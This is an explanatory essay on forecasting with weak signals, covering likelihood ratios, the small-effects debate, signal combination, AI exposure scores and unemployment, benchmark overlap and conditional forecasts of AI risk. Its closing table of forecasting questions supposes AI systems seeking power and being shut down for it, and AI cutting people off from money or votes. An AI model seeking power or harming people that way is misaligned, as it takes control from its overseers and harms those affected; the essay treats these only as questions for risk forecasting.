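A signal that explains less than 1% of the variance in a rare outcome may be as informative about each case as one that explains 13% of the variance in a common outcome. *At Variance*, a 1986 draft by the biostatistician James Hanley, uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. If half the population smokes, and 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, smoking multiplies the risk by nine but explains only 3.4% of the variance in who gets the disease. When someone quotes a low R² for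 a yes-or-no outcome, it is worth asking for the base rate before dismissing the signal.

The likelihood ratio carries over to a new setting only if the hit rate and false-alarm rate do too. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban flagged 126 topics that met all four criteria, including reasoning, AI agents, retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before answering) and world models (which predict how an environment will change). If 26.8% of these topics triple, as in the test, about 34 will do so by 2028. But the total number of papers at the five conferences rose from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, which made tripling much easier than in a field of constant size. If growth slows and the base rate drops to 5%, the same likelihood ratio gives 11%, or about 14 topics. The 126 also include topics with five to nine papers, which the test left out. A forecaster would do better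 to estimate the new base rate and then apply the ratio than to reuse the 26.8%.

### What the topic figures leave out

The p-value treats the 223 topics as separate cases, but related topics rise together. Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking lists the singular and plural forms of "large language model" and "diffusion model" as separate topics. In the 2025 data, "agent", "agents", "llm agents" and "multi-agent system" all met the criteria at once, so one development produced four flags.

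Suppose the 223 topics came in families of ten, and both the flags and the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5 within families. The formula for effective cases would then reduce the sample to about 69 topics, and the p-value would be about 0.03. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio, which would be 1.6–3.4 if the topics were independent, would widen to about 1.2–4.5, so the flag might be nearly useless or quite good. These correlations are plausible, but nobody has measured the actual ones.

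The 7.1% skill also assumes forecasts of exactly 26.8% for flagged topics and 7.2% for the others, which no one could have known in 2022 because those numbers come from the outcomes of 2023–2025. A real forecaster would have had to estimate them from earlier years. A forecast above about 43% for flagged topics would have made the overall score worse than the base rate's, even with a forecast of exactly 7.2% for the others.

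Hindsight may have influenced the criteria. Khanbayov and Kurban chose them after examining five known successes, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a method of rendering scenes that emerged at one of the conferences in 2024. They set the thresholds using only data up to 2021, but they chose which features to look at knowing how some of the topics later fared. They acknowledge that they tuned the criteria on these cases and say that a real test will require future proceedings.

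The base rate is also easy to beat here. One of the four criteria is fast recent growth, and a forecast based on growth alone might do as well as one using all four, but the study does not compare them. A simple forecast could also use a topic's size, since a topic with ten papers needs only 20 more to triple, while one with 300 needs 600 more.

The threshold of three times the 2022 count is also somewhat arbitrary. The field grew by a factor of 2.27, so a topic that tripled by 2025 increased its share of all papers by only about a third. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, and causal inference both peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 level and count as false alarms. The flag missed explosions including interpretability, at 4.4 times, and generative models, at 4.8 times, because both had appeared in the data before 2020 and so failed the requirement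 that a topic be new. Measuring how much each topic's share grew would use more of the information and show whether the flag separates large increases from small ones.

Finally, the outcome is a count of papers, which measures what researchers write about and what conferences accept. These may follow a technical advance, precede it or have little to do with one. A likelihood ratio of 2.35 for a surge in papers on world models therefore doesn't apply to the development of a working world model. Estimating a ratio for that would need a separate test with capability as the outcome.

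### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Many outcomes are quantities, such as a test score or the growth of employment. For these, forecasters usually report the correlation r between the signal and the outcome, or its square. If both follow a bell curve and their joint distribution is normal, the correlation fixes everything else. With the signal s and the outcome both measured in standard deviations from their averages,

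best forecast = r × s, and remaining standard deviation = √(1 − r²).

With a correlation of 0.3, the remaining standard deviation is 0.954 times the original, so the signal narrows the range of a forecast by only 4.6%. Suppose employment growth across occupations averages 1% a year with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Without the signal, a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes runs from −5.6% to 7.6%. When the signal is two standard deviations above its average, the midpoint of the range rises by 2.4 points, but the range is still more than twelve points wide, from −2.9% to 9.7%.

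The extremes change much more. Without the signal, an occupation has a 5% chance of growing by more than 7.6%. The general formula for the chance that an outcome exceeds a level c is

P(outcome > c) = 1 − Φ((c − r × s)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. For the top 5%, c is 1.645. With r = 0.3 and s = 2 the expression in brackets is 1.045/0.954 = 1.095, and the probability is 13.7%. The chance of a top-5% outcome has almost tripled. When the signal is two standard deviations below average, it drops to 0.9%.

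| Correlation | Explained variance | Narrowing of the range | Chance of a top-5% outcome, signal two SD high | Chance of a top-1% outcome, signal two SD high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.6% | 14% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 23% | 6.3% |

This is the main reason a weak signal can deserve attention even though it hardly improves the average forecast. But the signal is rarely that high. Under a normal distribution, it is more than two standard deviations above average about once in 44 readings, or once in nearly four years for independent monthly data. Most extreme outcomes also occur without such a reading beforehand. With a correlation of 0.3, only about one in thirteen top-5% outcomes follows a reading that high.

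The tail figures also depend on the normal assumption far more than the 4.6% does. A correlation of 0.3 can come entirely from ordinary cases, with no link at the extremes, or mostly from a few extreme ones. Counting how often the highest readings preceded extreme outcomes would test this directly, but 200 past cases would contain only four or five readings more than two standard deviations above the mean, too few to distinguish 14% from 5%. A forecaster can instead compare a larger group, such as the top fifth of readings, with the rest. If large outcomes are no more frequent in that group, the figure from the formula deserves little weight.

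### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for forty years about whether an effect matters if it explains 1% of the variance or less. *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985) estimates how much of the variance in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat comes from differences in skill between players. Players' long-run averages center on about 0.270 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025² = 0.000625. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that average is 0.270 × 0.730 = 0.197, so skill explains 0.32% of it.

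Abelson asked 61 psychologists at Yale who knew both baseball and statistics how much of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit in a single at-bat is explained by skill. Their median answer was 25%, and only one guessed too low. The share is small even when only very good and very poor players are compared. A batter who succeeds 32% of the time gets about 45% more hits than one who succeeds 22% of the time, but that difference explains 1.3% of the variance. Abelson concluded that explained variance misleads when small influences add up, as they do over a season.

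*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) had already proposed replacing the measure with two success rates, calculated by adding half the correlation to 50% and subtracting half from 50%. Its example is the average effect of psychotherapy, a correlation of 0.32, which critics had dismissed as explaining only 10% of the variance. Expressed as success rates of 66% with treatment and 34% without, the same effect looks much larger.

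The display describes an imaginary case in which half of the people receive the treatment and half of all outcomes are successes. For the topic flag, with its correlation of 0.27, it would show 63% against 37%. The real figures were 27% and 7%, so the display overstates the gap in percentage points and understates the ratio. In a large trial of aspirin, about 1.7% of participants had heart attacks without the drug and 0.9% had them with it. Rosenthal (1990) gives the correlation as 0.034, which the display turns into 51.7% against 48.3%. The gap appears to be 3.4 points when it was really 0.8, and readers can't see that aspirin nearly halved the risk.

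*Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)* (Randolph and Edmondson, 2005) recounts the published objections to the display, including that it is "terribly misleading". It reports that Rosenthal conceded that ratios or differences of the actual rates are better when outcomes are very lopsided. The paper still recommends the display when nobody has published the actual counts, but a forecaster who has the counts has no reason to use it.

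The display exaggerates in a different way when the variables are continuous. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) uses it to show that a correlation of 0.30 yields 65 correct predictions in 100, which adds half the correlation to the 50 expected by chance. A footnote says that adding a third is better when both variables are continuous and are split at the median. That gives 60 in 100, and the exact figure for normally distributed variables is 59.7.

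Funder and Ozer object to squaring correlations. In an example they take from a textbook, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's correlation with the winnings is 0.45 and the dime's is 0.89, twice as high, just as a dime is worth twice as much as a nickel. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that the dime matters four times as much.

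They are right about the size of the effect, but a forecaster also needs to know how much a signal reduces error. Someone who has to guess the winnings without seeing either coin has a typical error of 5.6 cents. Learning how the nickel landed reduces it to 5.0 cents, and learning how the dime landed reduces it to 2.5 cents. The dime's result is about five times as useful for reducing the error, so squaring does not exaggerate the difference for this purpose. A report on a signal can include both the correlation, which shows how far a forecast should move, and its square, which shows the share of squared error that the move removes.

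Funder and Ozer list correlations for familiar relationships as a guide to what is usual: 0.11 for antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, 0.14 for drugs such as ibuprofen and pain relief, and 0.44 for height and weight among American adults. The average in a review of 708 pooled results from social and personality psychology was 0.19. They suggest calling 0.05 very small, 0.10 small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, and they suspect that anything above 0.40 in psychology is an overestimate. On this scale, the topic flag is close to large. Such benchmarks are mostly useful for identifying implausible claims. A forecaster can't use them to judge whether a signal improves on the forecast already in use.

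The most consequential part of the dispute is whether small effects accumulate. Funder and Ozer compare a baseball player, who bats about 550 times in a season, with a new student, who has 20 social encounters a day and so reaches 550 in under a month. They conclude that a highly agreeable student should become noticeably more popular within weeks, even if agreeableness correlates at only 0.05 with the success of a single encounter. They accept that some effects fade, as when people get used to a stimulus.

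Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that the baseball example is the most favorable one possible. Abelson measured skill by the player's own long-run batting average, so over enough turns the predictor and the outcome are the same number. Nothing else that lasts can affect the result. For most signals other lasting causes do exist, and averaging doesn't remove them. If S is the variance that the signal explains, L the variance from other lasting causes, and N the variance from luck that changes every time, then the explained variance of an average over m occasions is

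R² = S/(S + L + N/m).

Averaging shrinks only the last term. Starting from Abelson's 0.32%, the formula gives:

| Occasions averaged | No other lasting causes | Other lasting causes are 1% of the remaining variance | Other lasting causes are 5% of the remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 24% | 14% | 5% |
| 550 | 64% | 21% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 22% | 6% |

Monthly employment by occupation would probably resemble the last column. Retirement rates and foreign competition also differ between occupations and persist for years, so adding more months of data would soon stop helping.

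Explained variance can even fall in the long run if the signal and the outcome both respond to the same passing influence. For example, people having a good day may report being both more sociable and happier. That part of the link cancels out over time, along with the luck. In one of Berggren and Flake's examples, a predictor explains 20% of the variance on a single occasion and 11% in the long run.

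Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that aspirin's correlation with fewer heart attacks is small mainly because most people in the trial were never going to have a heart attack. Bulletproof vests would have a similarly small correlation with survival in a study of the whole population, because hardly anyone gets shot. This reasoning doesn't show that a small correlation hides a large benefit when most of the people studied could have benefited.

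In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues found 48 papers that cited a recent defense of small effects. Of these, 31 cited it to argue that an effect was important, and none considered why the effect might not matter. They list ways an effect can grow outside a study, such as repetition or spreading from one person to another, and ways it can shrink, such as habituation or people acting to counter it. They want anyone who claims that an effect is important or unimportant to say which of these processes apply and why the opposing ones would be weaker.

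Researchers have tested whether effects accumulate over time in at least one field. The meta-analysis *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* found that studies covering longer periods reported smaller effects. This is hard to reconcile with steady accumulation, but the question isn't settled, because an earlier meta-analysis found some evidence that longer studies reported larger effects.

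Abelson made his argument conditional on statistical assurance that the effect was above zero, and he expected no gain where the influence doesn't repeat. A forecaster can check for that gain by measuring the signal against the outcome over the whole period of interest. If the question is about employment in three years, the correlation to report is the one with employment three years later, even though it must be estimated from far fewer independent cases.

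## How to combine several weak signals

Ten signals that each explain 4% of the variation in an outcome could together explain 40% of it or barely more than 4%. The total depends mostly on how much the signals overlap, and a forecaster can calculate it from two correlations.

### The gain from adding signals

Suppose there are k signals, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each has a correlation of r with the outcome and a correlation of ρ with every other signal. Since they are equally good, the best combination gives them equal weight, so the forecaster can simply add them up. The sum has a covariance of kr with the outcome (also scaled to a variance of 1). Its own variance is k, from the individual signals, plus k(k − 1)ρ, from the pairs. The explained variance is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the sum:

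R² = (kr)² / (k + k(k − 1)ρ) = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For signals with r = 0.2, this gives:

| Signals | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 20 | 80% | 28% | 12% | 6% |
| No limit | – | 40% | 13% | 7% |

As k grows, R² approaches r²/ρ. At ρ = 0.3 the limit is 13%, and ten signals already reach about 11%. Dividing k by 1 + (k − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent signals, which is 2.7 for ten signals at ρ = 0.3. The formula for effective cases has the same form because overlapping observations, like overlapping signals, repeat information.

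The column for ρ = 0 shows a best case that forecasters will rarely meet. Twenty-five such signals would explain the outcome completely, so a twenty-sixth could not exist. Signals linked only through the outcome still correlate with each other at about r², or 0.04 here, and ten of them would explain 29% of the variance in the outcome. If weak signals correlate with each other much more strongly than that, they probably share a data source, a trend or some other cause.

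Real signals are rarely equally good. If a forecaster already uses a signal with correlation r₁, adding one with correlation r₂ raises the explained variance by

(r₂ − ρr₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

A forecaster should judge a new signal by what it adds to the signals already in use, not by its own correlation with the outcome. A signal that has a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome adds nothing to one that has a correlation of 0.3 if the two signals correlate at 0.5. A signal that is useless alone can still improve a forecast when combined with another. Altitude may have no relationship with tomorrow's weather, but it affects barometer readings, so anyone comparing barometers in different towns should correct for it. If the barometer reading has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.6 with altitude, the correction raises the explained variance from 9% to 14%.

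### Adding up yes-or-no signals

For flags and other yes-or-no signals, the forecaster multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, or equivalently adds logarithms:

log odds after = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

The flag for fast-growing research topics had a likelihood ratio of 2.35, and 13.5% of topics tripled. In natural logarithms, the starting odds are −1.86, a raised flag adds 0.85, and an absent flag subtracts 0.69. If there were three such flags and all were raised, the total would be 0.70, or a probability of 67%. If two were raised and one was absent, the probability would be 30%. Ignoring the absent flag would give 46%, so a forecaster who counts only the signals that appeared will be too confident.

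The addition is correct only if the flags are independent among topics that triple and also among topics that don't. Suppose instead that in three cases out of ten a shared cause sets all the flags alike, and in the other seven they are independent. Each flag keeps its hit rate and false-alarm rate, but the meaning of agreement changes:

| Flags, all raised | Probability if independent | Probability with the shared cause |
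|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 46% | 36% |
| 3 | 67% | 38% |
| 5 | 92% | 33% |

Five raised flags are slightly weaker evidence than three, because independent flags would seldom all agree, so their agreement suggests that the shared cause raised them. A forecaster who said 92% in these cases would add 0.34 to the Brier score through miscalibration, while one who ignored all five flags and said 13.5% would add only 0.04.

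One correction is to divide the summed log likelihood ratios by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between signals among cases with the same outcome. This is exact for bell-curve signals that have equal correlations and equal spread in both outcome groups. For the five flags with a shared cause, where ρ is 0.3, the correction gives 52%, which is still too high but much closer than 92%. A cruder method is to group the flags by likely cause and count each group once.

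### Equal weights, fitted weights and shrinkage

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gathered evidence that giving signals of unequal value the same weight often predicts better than estimating their weights from past cases by regression. In one example, he predicted how faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Weights fitted on half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings of the other half, while equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty ratings, though that comparison included just 23 students.

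One sample of 111 students is weak evidence about weights, but Dawes also cites computer simulations. He concludes that a forecaster needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. The break-even formula explains why, since equal weights leave only one number to estimate, the overall size of the response. For ten signals with r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the expected explained variance on new cases is:

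| Past cases | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% | −7.0% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 9.9% |

The table favors equal weights because its signals are equally good. If the signals differed in quality, so that the best weights explained 15% and equal weights 11%, fitted weights would start to do better at about 180 cases. This is 18 cases per signal, consistent with Dawes's rule.

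A forecaster who weights signals equally still has to choose them and know whether each one should raise or lower the forecast. Dawes argues that people are good at this but bad at combining the information. In a study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. The direction of each signal has to come from prior knowledge, because choosing directions to fit past data made Novy-Marx's useless signals look significant.

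Economists found the same pattern when they combined whole forecasts. Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after simple combinations had repeatedly done better than sophisticated ones. Their best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of work, reports that the usual explanation is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that relationships change over time, so weights that were once right may become wrong.

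Another reason fitted weights seldom do significantly better than equal weights is that tests have little power to distinguish them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same underlying forecasts, variability in the models behind those forecasts can obscure even large differences due to the weights. So the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that equal weights are best, but a forecaster with few cases will seldom have evidence for anything more complicated.

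Averaging forecasts, unlike averaging signals, can understate the combined evidence. Suppose ten forecasters each see a different one of the ten signals above and sensibly move only a little from the base rate. Their average forecast also moves only a little, although their combined evidence justifies a movement 2.7 times as large. The plain average explains 6.5% of the variance, whereas the larger movement would explain 11%. The right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If all ten had seen the same signal, their average would need no adjustment.

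Shrinkage is a compromise between equal and fitted weights. Ridge regression chooses weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights toward zero. The lasso instead penalizes the sum of their absolute values and can set some weights to exactly zero. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) found that when signals are weak relative to noise, both methods predict better than searching for the best subset of predictors. In the setting that *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) analyzes, the best ridge penalty is proportional to the number of predictors per case divided by the signal strength, so halving the signal strength doubles the best penalty.

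Shrinking the fitted weights can improve forecasts substantially. Suppose twenty uncorrelated signals would together explain 10% of the variance if their true weights were known. With weights fitted on 200 cases without a penalty, they explain about 1% of the variance in new cases. Multiplying all the fitted weights by 0.53 raises that to about 5%. When the forecaster has good reasons for the signals' directions, shrinking the weights toward equality makes more sense than shrinking them toward zero. The data then move the weights away from equality only when the evidence is fairly strong.

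### Twelve exposure scores and unemployment

The best-known combination of weak signals in research on AI and jobs uses exposure scores for occupations. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tested twelve such scores, published over more than a decade. Some rate how routine an occupation is, some compare its tasks with the text of patents, and one rates how much language models could help with it.

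Frank and colleagues used data from state unemployment insurance offices, which record the last occupation of everyone receiving benefits. For each occupation, state and month from 2010 to 2020, they divided the number of people receiving benefits by the total of that number and the number employed. They called this ratio unemployment risk and used its logarithm as the outcome. The data had 140,274 rows.

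No single score explained much. A much-cited score by Frey and Osborne, the probability that computers could take over an occupation, explained 0.1% of the variation, and the best score, by Arntz and coauthors, explained 10.7%. The scores also disagreed with each other. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another. Combining all twelve with the lasso gave much better results:

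| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single score | 10.7% |
| All twelve scores | 29.8% |
| Baseline: skills, education, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Baseline plus all twelve scores | 75.5% |

An earlier version, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), used a slightly different set of scores and reported 29.1%, 57.9% and 76.2% for the last three rows. Frank and colleagues argue that the scores capture different aspects of exposure. Because the baseline already accounts for many alternative explanations, they interpret the additional 18.1 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment risk, though they don't claim to have established causality.

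By the combination formula, twelve scores that each explained 3% of the variation would together explain 8% if they correlated positively with each other at 0.33, which is about what an average shared variation of 11% implies. Reaching 30% would take something else, such as scores that correct each other, as an altitude reading corrects a barometer reading.

In the full model, four scores have positive weights, four have negative weights and four have weights of zero. The scores for robot exposure and computer use have the largest weights. Frey and Osborne's score has a negative weight, so a higher probability of computerization goes with lower unemployment risk when everything else in the model is held constant. In the earlier version, adding this score alone to the baseline raised the explained variation from 57.9% to 69.0%, again with a negative weight, which few people worried about automation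 would have predicted.

### Testing the exposure result

The data distinguish very few occupations. States report their figures on a federal form, the Department of Labor's *Distribution of Characteristics of the Insured Unemployed* (2001), which lists 22 civilian occupation groups and one for the military. A later copy, *Characteristics of the Insured Unemployed* (2012), lists the same groups. The data have 140,274 rows for 6,600 state-month combinations, or about 21 groups in each, which is consistent with the form.

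The exposure scores don't change over time. If each group has one value for each score, the 140,274 rows contain only about 22 different values of it. (Averaging detailed occupations according to each state's mix of jobs would add some variation, probably not much.)

An ordinary regression can match 22 group averages exactly if it has 21 unrelated numbers describing each group. The baseline already has eleven: ten summaries of the group's skill requirements and the share of its workers with a bachelor's degree. Frank and colleagues added twelve exposure scores, two more than an exact match requires. Twelve random numbers per group should therefore have raised the explained variation by about as much. The lasso's penalty and yearly updates to the skill data make this argument approximate, but the 18-point increase is still very weak evidence that the scores contain information about unemployment.

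The 29.8% is no more surprising. On average, twelve unrelated, arbitrary numbers would explain 12/21 of the variation between groups, or 29% of the total if half of all the variation in unemployment risk lies between groups. A single arbitrary number would explain about 2.4% of the total, and the median scores from the three generations of studies explained between 1.5% and 2.7%. Under the same assumption, the best of twelve useless scores would explain at least 10.7% about three times in ten.

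Frey and Osborne's score is harder to dismiss. Adding it to the baseline gained 11 points, while adding an arbitrary number would gain about 2 on average. But the score's direction was unexpected and it was one of several candidates, so it needs to be tested on other data.

Frank and colleagues found similar gains in ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. They don't mention keeping all of an occupation's rows in the same part. With an ordinary random split, every occupation in the test data would also have about 5,700 rows in the training data, so the model could do well just by learning which groups usually have high unemployment.

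A stricter test would hold out whole occupation groups, but 21 groups are far too few to fit twelve weights. Dawes's rule calls for 180 to 240 observations. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed occupations would be preferable but say that no better national data exist. Their tests on state totals have a similar problem, with only 50 states for twelve scores. Their data on changing skill requirements cover about 700 detailed occupations, and there the combined scores explained 61% more variance than the baseline. That result is less affected by small sample size, but some of the scores were built from the same skills database.

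None of these tests measures lead time. Frank and colleagues applied every score to the whole decade, although several first appeared late in that period or after it. The score for language models appeared after the unemployment data end, and those data end before the period that later labor-market studies examine. The links to unemployment risk also changed over time. Computer use became a stronger predictor until about 2016, then weakened, and by 2020 its link was negative.

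*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.8% and the 18 points as evidence for combining scores. Its warning against relying on one score is reasonable, because scores that disagree this much can lead to opposite conclusions about the same occupation. But the unemployment data don't establish that the combination predicts well. The paper also describes a study that repeated a widely used 2023 rating exercise with three 2026 language models as raters and found a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure. Averaging several raters would reduce this kind of error, but not errors from the rating instructions or task list they share.

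### How many signals AI benchmarks supply

Forecasters of AI capability can draw signals from dozens of benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines twelve from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions. The other four are proxies for paid work, including GDPval, which rates AI output on professional tasks through head-to-head comparisons. The main analysis uses the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve, where a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.

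Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If all twelve correlate equally with some later outcome, they are equivalent to 12/(1 + 11 × 0.79), or 1.24, independent signals. If each explained 4% of the variation in that outcome, all twelve together would explain about 5%. Zhu's own analysis also found heavy overlap. A single weighted sum of the scores captures 79.4% of their total variation, and a comparison with random data justified keeping only one factor, meaning one underlying dimension on which the models differ.

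The benchmarks overlap partly because newer models tend to do better on everything. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. A reference forecast that continues the trend already includes the part of the scores that changes with release date.

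The remaining differences between benchmarks contain some information. Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven, using either an equal-weighted average of the scores or three factors estimated from them. The average explained 77% of the variation across the four and the three factors explained 81%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The factors did better with ridge regression and the elastic net, a mixture of ridge and lasso. The average did better with two more flexible methods, which were fitted to only 96 cases. The main factor alone, with its fitted weights, explained just 11%. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determined that factor's direction.

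Ridge regression on the three factors predicted GDPval scores with an R² of 0.88. This is a strong relationship, but it has no lead time, because all the scores come from the same snapshot and the test divided the data by model, not by date. Someone who knows a model's scores on eleven benchmarks in July 2026 can estimate its GDPval score in that month, which is useful for filling a gap in a table or avoiding an expensive evaluation. The method can't forecast a future model's GDPval score, because the model's other benchmark scores aren't available yet.

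Mixing old and new models also raises the R². If release date accounted for half the variation in GDPval scores, the same errors would give an R² of 0.76 among models released at the same time. To measure lead, a researcher would have to make forecasts on many dates, each time predicting later GDPval scores from earlier data. Each date would supply one case instead of 96.

GDPval is also a benchmark, so predicting it well doesn't show that benchmarks predict employment or output. For those outcomes, adding a different kind of measurement would usually help more than adding another benchmark. If twelve benchmarks together explain 5% of the variance in an outcome, adding a measure of business adoption that has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome and none with the benchmarks would raise the total to 9%. A thirteenth benchmark like the others would add about a hundredth of a percentage point.

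## How to rate indicators for outcomes that have not happened yet

All the tests described so far need past outcomes. Someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has none, so they can't calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate. The remaining option is to ask people how much they would change their forecasts if an indicator occurred. Their answers, called conditional forecasts, give the indicator's value of information, which is how much someone expects a forecast to improve from learning the answer to another question.

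### Measuring an expected update

The calculation starts from a forecaster's current probability of the outcome, p, the probability that the indicator will occur, q, and the updated probability of the outcome if it does, p₁. The updated probability if the indicator doesn't occur, p₀, follows from these, because the two updates have to average out to the current forecast:

p = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀.

A forecaster whose numbers break this rule expects to move in a known direction later and might as well move now.

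The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran most of the studies in this section, measures the size of an update by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a move from p to p′ this is

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)),

in units called bits. It is zero if the forecast stays where it was. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, take the average divergence over the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and divide it by the entropy of the current forecast,

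H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures the forecaster's uncertainty, which is the most that any indicator could remove. An indicator that settled the question completely would remove all of it and score 100%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) at 25%. An indicator has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the person's forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%.

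| Result | Probability | New forecast | KL divergence (bits) | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator occurs | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 | 0.335 |
| Indicator doesn't occur | 80% | 29.7% | 0.008 | 0.878 |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 0.042 | 0.769 |

The entropy of a 25% forecast is 0.811 bits, so the indicator scores 0.042/0.811, or 5.2% of the maximum. The average entropy also falls by 0.042 bits, from 0.811 to 0.769. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average divergence always equals the average fall in entropy, although the two can differ for a single result. For example, if the indicator doesn't occur, the forecast moves closer to 50% and the forecaster becomes less certain, but the divergence is still positive.

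The expected Brier score falls from 0.1875 to 0.1787, or by 4.7%. The forecaster therefore believes the indicator explains 4.7% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this example to show how much the better questions in their study were worth to participants, so even those questions were weak indicators by the participants' own estimates.

For rare outcomes, the two percentages can differ widely. In a second example, a skeptic puts catastrophe at 1%, gives an indicator a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it occurs and 0.41% if it doesn't. On average, the indicator removes 9.5% of the skeptic's entropy but only 1.4% of the expected Brier score. Entropy is sensitive to proportional changes in a small probability, while the Brier score depends on changes in percentage points. The entropy figure is more relevant to someone who would act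 differently if a 1% risk tripled. But a reader who mistakes the 9.5% for a share of the variance will think the indicator much stronger than the skeptic does.

### From expert maps to rated questions

Earlier researchers looked for warning signs without putting numbers on them. For *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone asked 25 experts, in fields from machine learning to animal cognition, what deep learning could not yet do. They turned the answers into milestones on the way to AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. These included causal reasoning, common sense and learning from small amounts of data. They proposed mapping the milestones, with an arrow from each one to the others it would help bring about. Those with the most outgoing arrows would serve as "canaries", because progress on them should lead to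 progress in many other areas. Cremer and Whittlestone intended groups of experts to draw these maps together, but they drew the first one themselves and called the results preliminary.

The number of arrows leading from a milestone doesn't determine how much a forecaster should update when AI reaches it. If an outcome requires the milestone, the milestone's hit rate is 100%. But if AI would also reach it in half of the futures without the outcome, reaching it only doubles the odds of the outcome. Failing to reach it would be much stronger evidence against the outcome.

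McCaslin and colleagues also began with interviews but then had people rate the results. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with explicit criteria for a yes or no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each of a much shorter list. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the shortlisted questions, with four to six experts on each. Some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum:

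| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, votes, travel or the internet by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
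| No AI by 2070 is both highly capable and well aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (from a forecasting platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

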